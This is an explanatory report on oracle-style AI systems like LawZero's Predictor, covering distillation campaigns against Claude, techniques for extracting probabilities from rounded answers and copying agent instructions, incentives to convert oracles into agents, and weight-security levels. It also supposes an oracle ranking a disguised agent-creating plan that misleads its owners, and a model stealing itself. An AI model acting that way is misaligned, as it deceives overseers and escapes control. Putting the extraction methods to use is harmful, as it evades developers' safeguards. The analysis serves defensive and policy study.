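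AI agents can also resemble insiders. OpenAI's models moved through its research environment without first having to break into the company, because OpenAI was already running them there. An oracle takes no actions, so it could not do this by itself. But a developer that uses coding agents to build and maintain the software around its oracle may be giving those agents a way to reach the weights. The agents would then need the same restrictions as human employees, even if the oracle itself were safe.

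Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers. This kept the attackers' data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company. Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers will depend partly on speed, because repairing a flaw after a thief has copied the weights protects only the next version of the model.

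## Copying a model through its answers

A person who can't reach an oracle's files can still ask it questions and use the answers to train another model to respond similarly. Researchers call this distillation. The model that gives the answers is called the teacher, and the one trained on them is called the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but an outsider needs only a customer account to do the same.

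### How a student learns from a teacher

The copier works in three steps:

1. Choose the questions, usually many variations on the subjects where the teacher is strongest.
2. Send them to the teacher and record the answers.
3. Train the student, often an open-weight model, until its answers to the same questions match.

The last step needs a measure of how far apart the two models are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single question is

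loss = the sum, over all possible answers, of T(answer) × log [T(answer) / S(answer)]

T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an answer. If the teacher gives rain a probability of 70 per cent and the student gives it 50 per cent, the loss is about 0.08. The loss falls to about 0.006 when the student's probability reaches 65 per cent, and to zero when the two probabilities are equal.

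Most chatbots show their users text without the probabilities behind it, so the copier has to treat whatever the teacher wrote as the correct answer and minimise −log S(what the teacher wrote), the same loss as in fine-tuning on trajectories. With enough answers, the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's, but each answer is only one random draw from those probabilities. If a model writes "rain" 70 per cent of the time, a copier needs about 2,100 answers to estimate that figure to within a percentage point or so, whereas a Predictor gives it in a single answer. In practice the copier needs fewer, because the student also learns from similar questions.

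### What an oracle's answers give away

The table shows the most information that one answer can carry, and the total for 16 million answers. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved about that many exchanges.

| What the oracle reports | Possible answers | Most information per answer | 16 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 2 megabytes |
| Nearest 10 per cent | 11 | 3.5 bits | 7 megabytes |
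| Two decimals | 101 | 6.7 bits | 13 megabytes |
| Three decimals | 1,001 | 10 bits | 20 megabytes |

These are upper limits, and an oracle reaches them only if all its possible answers are equally likely. If most questions are about things that almost certainly won't happen, nearly every answer is a probability close to zero, and the copier learns little from it. Still, more precise answers are more useful to customers and also make the oracle easier to copy.

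Even 20 megabytes is only 1/7,000 of the 140 gigabytes in a model with 70 billion weights, so nobody could rebuild the weights from these answers. The student model must already contain most of the knowledge it needs, and training on the answers corrects it where the teacher model is more accurate.

A chatbot reveals much more per answer than a Predictor that returns only probabilities. If the chatbot writes 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers contain 16 billion tokens, 160 times as many as in the fine-tuning example from the section on retraining. Such a Predictor would probably be slower to copy, but it would lose some of this advantage if it also showed customers the text its Explainer writes.

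*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes an attack that used the answers of two small OpenAI models to recover the weights of their last layer for less than $20. That layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into scores for tens of thousands of possible next words. Because so many scores depend on so few numbers, the scores follow a pattern that reveals the layer. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a model's knowledge. A Predictor that returns one number per question would not reveal the same pattern.

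### Rounding the answers

An oracle's developer could make copying harder by rounding the probabilities, but a patient copier can recover much of the lost precision. Suppose the oracle says yes only when it considers an event more likely than not, and it says no to rain tomorrow. The copier then asks whether it will rain *or* a computer will draw a random number between 0 and 1 that is below 0.4. If the chance of rain is p, the chance that at least one of these happens is

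p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

This is more than 50 per cent whenever p is above about 17 per cent, so a yes means the chance of rain is between about 17 and 50 per cent. By changing the 0.4, the copier can roughly halve the range with each question, and about ten questions give the chance to three decimal places. The method works only if the oracle's probabilities are consistent with one another, and LawZero is trying to build such an oracle.

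Rounding to yes or no makes copying about ten times as expensive, but it also makes the answers less useful to honest users. A customer who uses the oracle to screen for a serious harm may need to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 5 in 10,000, and even rounding to two decimals turns both into zero. Rounding the log-odds to whole numbers from −10 to 10 would keep them apart and reveal at most 4.4 bits per answer. But it would report 50 and 60 per cent as the same, so it wouldn't help a doctor choose between treatments with those chances of success.

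### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its Claude models. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
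| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The resellers also mixed the companies' questions with those of unrelated customers.

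Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

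These details are specific, and Anthropic is well placed to collect them because it runs the servers. But it did not publish the records, so outsiders have to trust a competitor that also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Other American companies have made similar complaints. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract abilities from Gemini.

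DeepSeek's grading requests are the most relevant to an oracle. DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, which scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. An oracle could do this job well even though it only answers questions. Someone training an agent could ask it how likely each attempt was to achieve the goal and use the probability as the score.

The reinforcement learning programme in the retraining section, with 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, would need 160,000 such scores, which is close to the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The agent might learn to exploit the oracle's mistakes, but the copier could reduce this risk by checking some attempts independently.

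### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

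The advisory gives much less public evidence for these attributions than Anthropic did. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models the companies allegedly used and the abilities they wanted, but they do not explain how the agencies linked the requests to either company. These entries cite only one source, DeepSeek's technical report, for a training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

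Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which it dates to early 2025. But the models it lists include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Later versions of R1 or V3 might explain part of this, though the advisory doesn't mention any. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so using it required no evasion.

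None of this shows that the main accusation is wrong. Intelligence agencies often withhold evidence to protect their sources, and the advisory agrees with what Anthropic reported in February about three of the companies. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies, which would make this agreement weaker evidence.

### Telling copiers from customers

Limiting the number of questions per account would have done little against the campaigns Anthropic describes, because their 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. An honest customer can easily need more. The planner described in the section on scaffolds sends 140 queries for each decision, so 700 queries would cover only five decisions of a 50-step task.

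Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs the agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability.

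Many of an oracle's best customers would look much like people trying to copy it. A hospital that used the oracle as a guardrail would send it similar questions day and night, perhaps from dozens of accounts. Suppose 100 of the oracle's 10,000 customers are copiers, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the others. It would flag 90 copiers and 198 honest customers.

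How the developer responds to suspected copying matters more for an oracle than for a chatbot. The agencies suggest giving suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or sending them to a weaker model without telling them, and they also recommend altering answers. Altered answers could spoil a copier's data, but a hospital wrongly suspected of copying might approve a dangerous treatment because it secretly received altered risk estimates. Altering answers would also defeat the purpose of an honest oracle. Openly refusing to answer or asking the customer for proof of identity would be safer, though either would tell real copiers that they had to change accounts.

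### Copying how an agent works

Someone copying a model can also learn from a stronger agent without training any weights. Many commercial agents follow written instructions for particular kinds of work, and often show customers a record of what they did. In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these records to rewrite a weaker agent's instructions, without changing its model, software or tools.

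They chose 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms and comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet, and made 30 versions of each. For each kind, their method worked as follows:

1. It gave one version to the stronger agent and saved the record of a successful run.
2. A helper model turned the record into a general procedure without the details of that version.
3. The weaker agent tried the same version several times, and the helper compared its failures with the successful run.
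4. The helper rewrote the instructions to spell out what the weaker agent had missed, and the weaker agent tried again, for up to five rounds.

The researchers then tested the weaker agent on the other 29 versions. One task required reading economic tables that gave the year only once for every four quarters. The stronger agent filled in the missing years without being told to, while the weaker agent matched figures to the wrong dates. The new instructions were to carry each year forward and check that each one had four quarters before continuing.

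A weaker agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, completed 21 per cent of the tasks without instructions and 31 per cent with the stronger agents' own instructions. With rewritten instructions it completed between 72 and 80 per cent, depending on which of four stronger agents the method had copied. Those four completed between 70 and 80 per cent themselves. For each kind of task, the method needed on average one query to the stronger agent, an hour of work and about $6 for the helper model.

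In a separate test on five hard tasks, the rewritten instructions led to success 43 per cent of the time when the helper model saw only the weaker agent's failures. When it also saw the stronger agent's successful run, the rate rose to 71 per cent. So the copied record helped, but a good helper model could achieve a lot without it.

The weaker agent acquired a detailed recipe for each kind of task and would need a new recipe for a new kind, so the results don't mean that it became as capable as the stronger agents in general. Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that the stronger agent could do and the weaker one could not, even with the same instructions, which left a lot of room for improvement. The 29 test versions also had the same goal and procedure as the version the method had learned from.

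Hiding the intermediate steps from customers only partly protected the agent from being copied. On five of the tasks, it cut the copy's success rate from 79 to 68 per cent. It also made the agent harder for honest customers to check.

An oracle on its own has no runs to record, but an agent built around one does. If LawZero showed customers such an agent's code and query records, the customers could copy its methods in the same way. They would still lack the Predictor's estimates and would have to get estimates from another model.

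### A distilled copy and a stolen one

Someone who steals the weights gets every ability the model has, including those nobody has thought to ask about. A distilled copy learns only from the answers the copier collected. If these were all about chemistry, the copy may predict chemical reactions almost as well as the original but know no more about computer networks than it did before. The copy may also be too small to learn everything the original could teach it.

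The public evidence is consistent with this but doesn't show how large the difference is. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that foreign copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. This lag could mean that distillation helps Chinese companies follow but not catch up, but it could also result from their own research and a shortage of chips.

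Distillation doesn't always produce a stronger student. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on another model's successful hacking runs, and it didn't improve. To measure the effect of distillation, a developer could train two copies of the same student, one on a teacher's answers and the other on the same amount of freely available data, then compare them on subjects the questions covered and subjects they didn't.

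If a guardrail withholds the oracle's answers about how to make a virus more dangerous, the copier can't train a student model on them, but a thief who takes the weights can ask the same questions without the guardrail. Distillation could still make the student better at reasoning in general, and the copier could then train it on dangerous material from other sources.

Distillation is much easier to attempt than stealing the model's files, however. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 16 billion tokens in the earlier example would cost $160,000. The copier doesn't need an inside accomplice or an unknown software flaw. A company that wants a useful competing product may therefore prefer distillation. But a state that wants an oracle's full abilities, including those its developer withholds from customers, still has reason to steal the files.

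### The dispute over the word "theft"

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, but it objects to the false accounts, the evasion of its restrictions and the use of its answers to build a competing product.

The day after the agencies published their advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless. A spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use, and that some American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said the accusations had no legal basis, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

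The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but that doesn't address the complaint about false accounts. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because distilling a model whose developer has published the weights and allows this use is different from hiding one's identity to get around a ban.

A stronger objection is that the American companies collected enormous amounts of their own training data from the internet, often without permission and perhaps against the websites' terms. Courts are still deciding whether this was lawful. After Anthropic's disclosure, Elon Musk accused the company of stealing training data "at massive scale". Just Security, which argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies, replies that copyright holders can sue American developers in American courts, and that the United States has a security interest in the matter whether or not its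 companies behaved well. That interest may justify a government response, but it doesn't make "theft" the right word for the copying.

The legal position is also unclear. A customer who breaks the terms of service may be in breach of contract, and using false credentials may itself be a crime. Just Security acknowledges that it is a new question whether answers a company sells to the public can count as its trade secrets. Lyu and colleagues use "theft" even when someone with ordinary customer access only studies what the service displays, which many people would call learning from a competitor.

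Whether distillation counts as theft matters to an oracle's developer mainly because it affects which remedies are available. Even if a customer pays for every answer, gives a real name and lives in a country where distillation is lawful, a student model trained on those answers could run without guardrails, and its owner could train it to act as an agent.

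## Who would convert an oracle, and what they would gain

Turning an oracle into an agent takes work, so people will do it only if they expect the agent to be worth more than the answers. Their gain depends on whether they own the oracle, pay to ask it questions, or have stolen a copy.

### Why an owner might want an agent

The best-known argument that owners will convert such systems is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern. A "tool AI", a slightly broader idea than an oracle, is any system that works out what to do and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, wrote that a tool and an agent differ in one step. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool then displays the action while the agent carries it out.

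Gwern's economic argument is that the person who acts on the oracle's answers slows the work. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and at each one the oracle answers in 6 seconds and a person takes 54 seconds to read the answer and act on it. The task takes 50 minutes. An oracle that answered instantly would save only 5 minutes, while software that instantly did the person's part would save 45. People can also make the results worse. In chess, a person who chose among a computer's suggested moves once played better than the computer alone, but Gwern notes that from about 2007 the person's mistakes increasingly decided these games.

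This argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker in medicine, for example, where a doctor who spends five minutes checking an oracle's advice barely delays a treatment that lasts months. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

In the other half of the essay, Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Similarly, a robot arm that moved at random would almost never grip anything, so a system trained on records of those movements would learn little about gripping. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since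 an agent can always decline to act and just answer.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and it doesn't account for safety. Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which parts of a question to concentrate on and a training program's choice of which examples to use next. Neither requires power over the outside world or preferences about it, so an oracle could be built with both. AlphaGo is a better example of the agency that worries Bengio and colleagues, because its training rewarded it for winning.

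*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly argues that an AI that can't experiment will fall behind those that can. When two things occur together, observation alone often can't show which causes the other. But an oracle can learn from experiments that other people have run, and Scientist AI is supposed to propose new ones. Waiting for people to run them would make it slower, so the disadvantage is again one of time.

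### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern in the discussion of his own post, *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). Barak thinks a model trained to predict text can add intelligence to a person or another AI, just as a forklift with no plans of its own lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter.

He agrees that agents are useful and that people can build them on top of a predictor, but he claims that prediction on fixed data supplies most of the intelligence. A model can learn from trillions of examples this way because each one gives immediate feedback. A model that had to act and wait for a reward could never get through so many. He estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computing in chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation.

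That share has probably fallen. Reinforcement learning took up to 8 per cent of the chip-hours for the final Olmo 3 reasoning model. A small share of the computing can also greatly change what a model can do. The Chinese company Z.ai attributes every gain of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 to training after pretraining, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

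Even if Barak is right, his argument gives an owner no reason to leave an oracle as it is, because it implies that someone who has trained a good predictor has already done most of the work of building an agent. A commenter on his post made this point, citing AutoGPT as evidence that the conversion is easy and adding that competition pushes developers towards it.

### RAND's two worlds

For RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimated how much an economy would gain from agents. He compared a Tool World, in which AI only assists people, with an Agent World, in which it can replace them. In the Agent World, the economy's output is

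Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + w × N)]^0.65

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of w people, where w is between 1 and 10. If there are as many agents as people and w is 1, the workforce doubles and output rises by 57 per cent, before counting any gains from what the agents invent. In the Tool World, N is zero, and AI contributes only by making human researchers 10 to 90 per cent more productive.

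Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World's. A few extreme runs account for much of that difference. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 1.7 times as large. In 2 per cent of runs, the Tool World's economy ends up larger, because agents in those runs are inefficient and computing is scarce.

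Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result follows largely from the assumptions. The human population limits growth in the Tool World but not in the Agent World. The model also assumes that agents are safe and can replace any worker, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political resistance. An oracle that made researchers five times as productive would be outside the range he allows for tools.

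The model leaves out the dangers of agents, so its figures measure how tempting agents are, not whether building them is a good idea. Sytsma calculates that the Tool World would be the better choice if its greater safety were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on the decision-maker's risk aversion. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the figure would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. That is little to give up to avoid a catastrophe, but an owner who converts an oracle receives some of the extra income, while most of the risk falls on everyone else.

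A single owner would also gain much less than the difference between the two worlds, because other companies already sell agents. The owner's gain depends on how much better an agent built on the oracle would be than those agents.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

An owner might also convert an oracle because it recommends being converted. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who helped propose oracles in 2012, imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, and may be more capable than any of the owner's staff. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

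Some readers objected that a system able to devise such a plan must already be an agent. Armstrong replied that it might only be ranking plans by quality, and that one of them happens to involve running the same software as an agent. His reply fits the Predictor well, because if someone includes "retrain the Predictor to run this project" in a list of options, the Predictor can give it the highest chance of success without preferring it to the others.

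"Almost any goal" is too strong, though, because retraining a model to book one train ticket takes longer than booking the ticket. The plan makes more sense for a large, open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. Another reader suggested giving tools only limited goals, as Google Maps has. Armstrong answered that anyone who could reliably state a limited goal for a very capable system would have solved most of the safety problem. Google Maps stays within limits because its programmers let it search only for routes.

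An owner can reject a plan that openly proposes an agent, but Armstrong points out that the ranking might favour a disguised one. Suppose the open version has a 40 per cent chance of success, because people would notice the danger and stop it halfway, while the same plan under a harmless description has 90 per cent. A program that picks the plan most likely to succeed will pick the misleading description, even if nobody intends the deception. The owner could guard against this by separately asking the Predictor whether each plan would create an agent and how likely people would be to object if they understood it.

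### What a customer gains

A customer who puts an oracle in a scaffold mainly saves human time, as Gwern describes. If a company gets 1,000 answers a day and its staff spend two minutes on each, the work takes about 33 hours a day. The company may start by checking every answer, then check one in ten, and finally let a program act on all of them.

The customer may profit from removing its checkers even when society loses. Suppose the checkers cost $20,000 a month and prevent one mistake a month, which would cost the customer $5,000 and other people $50,000. Removing them gains the customer a net $15,000 a month, while everyone else loses $50,000.

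Most customers who want an agent don't need to convert an oracle, because they can buy an agent or download an open-weight model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. A customer would convert an oracle mainly if its forecasts were clearly better than an ordinary agent's. The more accurate LawZero makes its Predictor, the more customers will have this reason to convert it.

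### Asking an oracle to design an agent

Instead of converting the oracle, a customer could use it to design a separate agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises this worry using the example of asking how to cure cancer, since a truthful answer might include building an agent to do the research. Someone could also ask for such a design directly.

An oracle that only estimates probabilities would still be useful for this. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ideas for training an agent, and each costs $160,000 to test, the estimate for a reinforcement learning programme in the section on retraining. Testing them all would cost $160 million. If the developer asks the oracle how well each would work and tests only the ten most promising, the tests would cost $1.6 million, plus the cost of asking 1,000 questions. This works only if the oracle can predict the results of AI experiments, which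 is the kind of scientific forecasting it is meant for.

The resulting agent would have its own weights, so the oracle's developer could not monitor it or cut it off. It might also be more capable than a converted oracle, because its designers could design every part of it for acting. A guardrail could block questions about training powerful agents, but it would have to distinguish them from similar questions about ordinary software.

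The developer could also remove recent research on training agents from the oracle's data, but a customer could paste the missing papers into the question.

### What a thief gets with the weights

Someone who steals a copy of the oracle can ask it as many questions as the available computers can handle. The owner has no record of those questions and cannot cut off access by closing an account.

A thief might not need to turn the oracle into an agent. Nick Bostrom warns, in a passage Gwern quotes, that an oracle working as intended would be "a source of immense power" for whoever operates it. A government could use one to plan a military campaign and have people carry out the plan.

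For an agent, the thief still needs several other things:

- **Computers.** The model needs enough fast memory to hold its weights, and many copies if it is to do a lot of work.
- **A scaffold.** Free ones exist for language models, but the thief would have to adapt one to a Predictor.
- **Engineers.** Someone has to get an unfamiliar model running without documentation, and then retrain it.
- **Later versions.** The owner goes on improving the oracle, while the thief's copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief can improve it too.

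A rival AI company already has most of these, but not the owner's later versions. A criminal group may have none of them, but could hire a few engineers and rent computers.

### Running a model with a trillion parameters

Several current models are about this size or larger. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about one trillion parameters, and Tunguz gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The table shows what it takes to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model on rented servers that each have eight 80-gigabyte chips and cost $3 per chip-hour.

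| Storage per weight | Memory for the weights | Servers | Memory left over | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2,000 GB | 4 | 560 GB | $840,000 |
| 1 byte | 1,000 GB | 2 | 280 GB | $420,000 |
| Half a byte | 500 GB | 1 | 140 GB | $210,000 |

The leftover memory holds intermediate results for the questions in progress. Storing the weights in fewer bytes means rounding them, which often does little harm but might matter in an oracle that has to estimate very small risks.

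Doing a lot of work takes many more chips. Reading a question of 2,000 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, at two operations per weight for each token. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the four servers in the first row can answer about three such questions a second. The planner from the section on scaffolds, which sends 140 queries for each of 50 decisions, would need about 36 minutes per task. The thief would need about 810 chips, costing $21 million a year, to complete 1,000 tasks a day.

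Many large models need less computing than this because they use only some of their weights for each token. One version of Qwen3 uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights. At that proportion, about 76 chips would be enough, although every copy would still have to keep all its weights in memory. The planner could also save work by processing the shared part of its questions only once.

So a criminal group could afford to run one copy, but only a large company or a state could run thousands. Even they might have trouble finding enough chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for models' output appears to be growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply it.

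### Reasons to steal a model

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, informal post, Dave Banerjee compares the possible motives for theft. He doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs, and could respond by releasing its best model. Selling a copy to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but he is unsure the weights would be worth that much if a free model is only months behind.

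He also expects the thief to learn little about how the developer made the model. The weights reveal its architecture, but not the training methods, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents that the thief can get it to repeat. Some activists might publish the weights on principle. He thinks a state would be unlikely to publish them, because the developer could prove the theft, for example by having trained the model to respond to a secret phrase.

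Removing the safeguards is a more serious motive. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. He also lists the possibility that a model steals itself, which an oracle could not do unless someone had already turned it into an agent.

Banerjee thinks a thief would gain the most from an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his example, the model makes research five times as fast, so in six months its owner would make progress that used to take 30. A rival without the model would fall another 24 months behind in that time, but one with a stolen copy and equally good staff and computers could keep pace. Banerjee thinks such a theft could even let a lagging country overtake the leader. But the leader would still have the model too, so to overtake it the thief would also need some other advantage, such as better chips or more willingness to take risks.

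An oracle could have this kind of value without being converted if researchers used its forecasts to choose which experiments to run. Converting it would let the thief automate the experiments too.

### How long a stolen lead would last

A thief who wants an agent could instead download the best open-weight model and train that. Stealing is worthwhile only if the stolen model is enough better, and its advantage lasts for roughly

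lead = lag of open-weight models behind released closed ones + time by which the stolen model is ahead of those released

Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best models overall on its index of general capability. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score.

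Tests of particular skills give similar or longer lags. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the hacking lag at six to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025.

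The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. That would turn four months into nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that such comparisons use simple scaffolds instead of the ones developers train their models in, so they may not show how good an agent each model can become.

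These estimates give an upper limit on the thief's lead only if the stolen model is no better than those its developer has released. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. If the stolen oracle were eight months ahead of anything on the market, the lead would be about a year. The estimates are also little help in judging the quality of a Predictor's forecasts, since there is no open-weight Predictor to compare it with.

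For many crimes, stealing a model to gain a few months' lead is hardly worth the trouble. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, to attack the web browser Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. But progress is uneven, and models sometimes improve a lot in a few months. AISI says that two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability it had ever observed. Someone who stole a model just after such a jump would gain a bigger advantage than a few months' lead usually gives.

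### Racing to be first

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that competition could undermine an oracle's safety. The first developer to build a very powerful AI may gain a large advantage over everyone else, and developers who drop precautions to save time are more likely to be first. Keeping a system as an oracle is one precaution they might drop, because an agent would work faster and earn more.

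A made-up example shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Two equally good developers are racing for a prize worth 100 points. If one drops precautions while the other keeps them, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but it also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves it with nothing.

| Value of second place | Expected points with precautions | Expected points without |
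|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 90 | 95 | 87 |

A developer gains by dropping precautions if the winner takes everything, but not if second place is worth nearly as much as first, because the extra chance of winning then doesn't make up for the risk. In the winner-takes-all case, the other developer has the same reason to drop precautions. If both do, their chances of winning are equal again, but a disaster is more likely.

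The argument assumes that being first brings a large and lasting advantage, that precautions take significant time, and that developers can't agree to keep them or check whether others do. It also assumes that developers care less about a disaster than about losing. In the example, the developer loses only the prize if there is a disaster. If the developer also counted the harm to everyone else, it might keep its precautions even when the winner takes everything.

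Open-weight models have caught up with leading models within months, which is some evidence against a lasting advantage. Barak also expects many agents with competing goals, rather than a single dominant one, if most of their intelligence comes from predictors that many people can use. But both points could fail if AI begins to speed up AI research as much as in Banerjee's example, because the leader's advantage would then grow over time unless others obtained the same model.

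A theft would put more pressure on an owner to convert its oracle into an agent. Suppose the owner is a year ahead and believes it has time to be careful. If a rival steals the weights and retrains them as an agent, the owner loses most of that lead and faces a competitor with the same knowledge and fewer restrictions. The owner may then convert its own oracle to keep up. Because thefts by states are hard to detect, it might do so on a strong suspicion alone.

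## Protecting weights from theft

A developer can't take back a stolen copy of its oracle, so it has to protect the weights before they are stolen. RAND's 2024 study of theft describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five classes of attacker. Each level also requires the measures from all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
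| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, access controls, a cloud company's guards and locks |
| SL2 | Lone professionals, and untargeted attacks by capable groups | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies, approval by two people, narrow interfaces, staff screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Separate hardware, encryption during use, physical limits on outgoing data |
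| SL5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | Complete isolation of stored weights, vetted hardware makers, armed guards |

RAND thought many organisations already had most of the measures at the lower levels, which rely largely on existing products and good practice. Costs rise steeply above those levels. SL4 may require a company to change how it builds its data centres, and it depends partly on a form of encryption that was not ready in mid-2024. RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the work would take years, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers, whereas a system at the lower levels can "likely" stop its attackers.

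### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places. Making another copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and RAND would let no more than 20 people make one. These limits make it harder for a thief to find a forgotten copy on a badly protected machine. But a popular service still needs copies of the weights in the memory of many servers.

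Two people also have to approve any change to the software that controls access to the weights. To see how this works together with a limit on staff, suppose a spy has a 2 per cent chance of recruiting any given employee with access, and each recruitment is independent.

| Employees with access | Chance of recruiting at least one | Chance of recruiting at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
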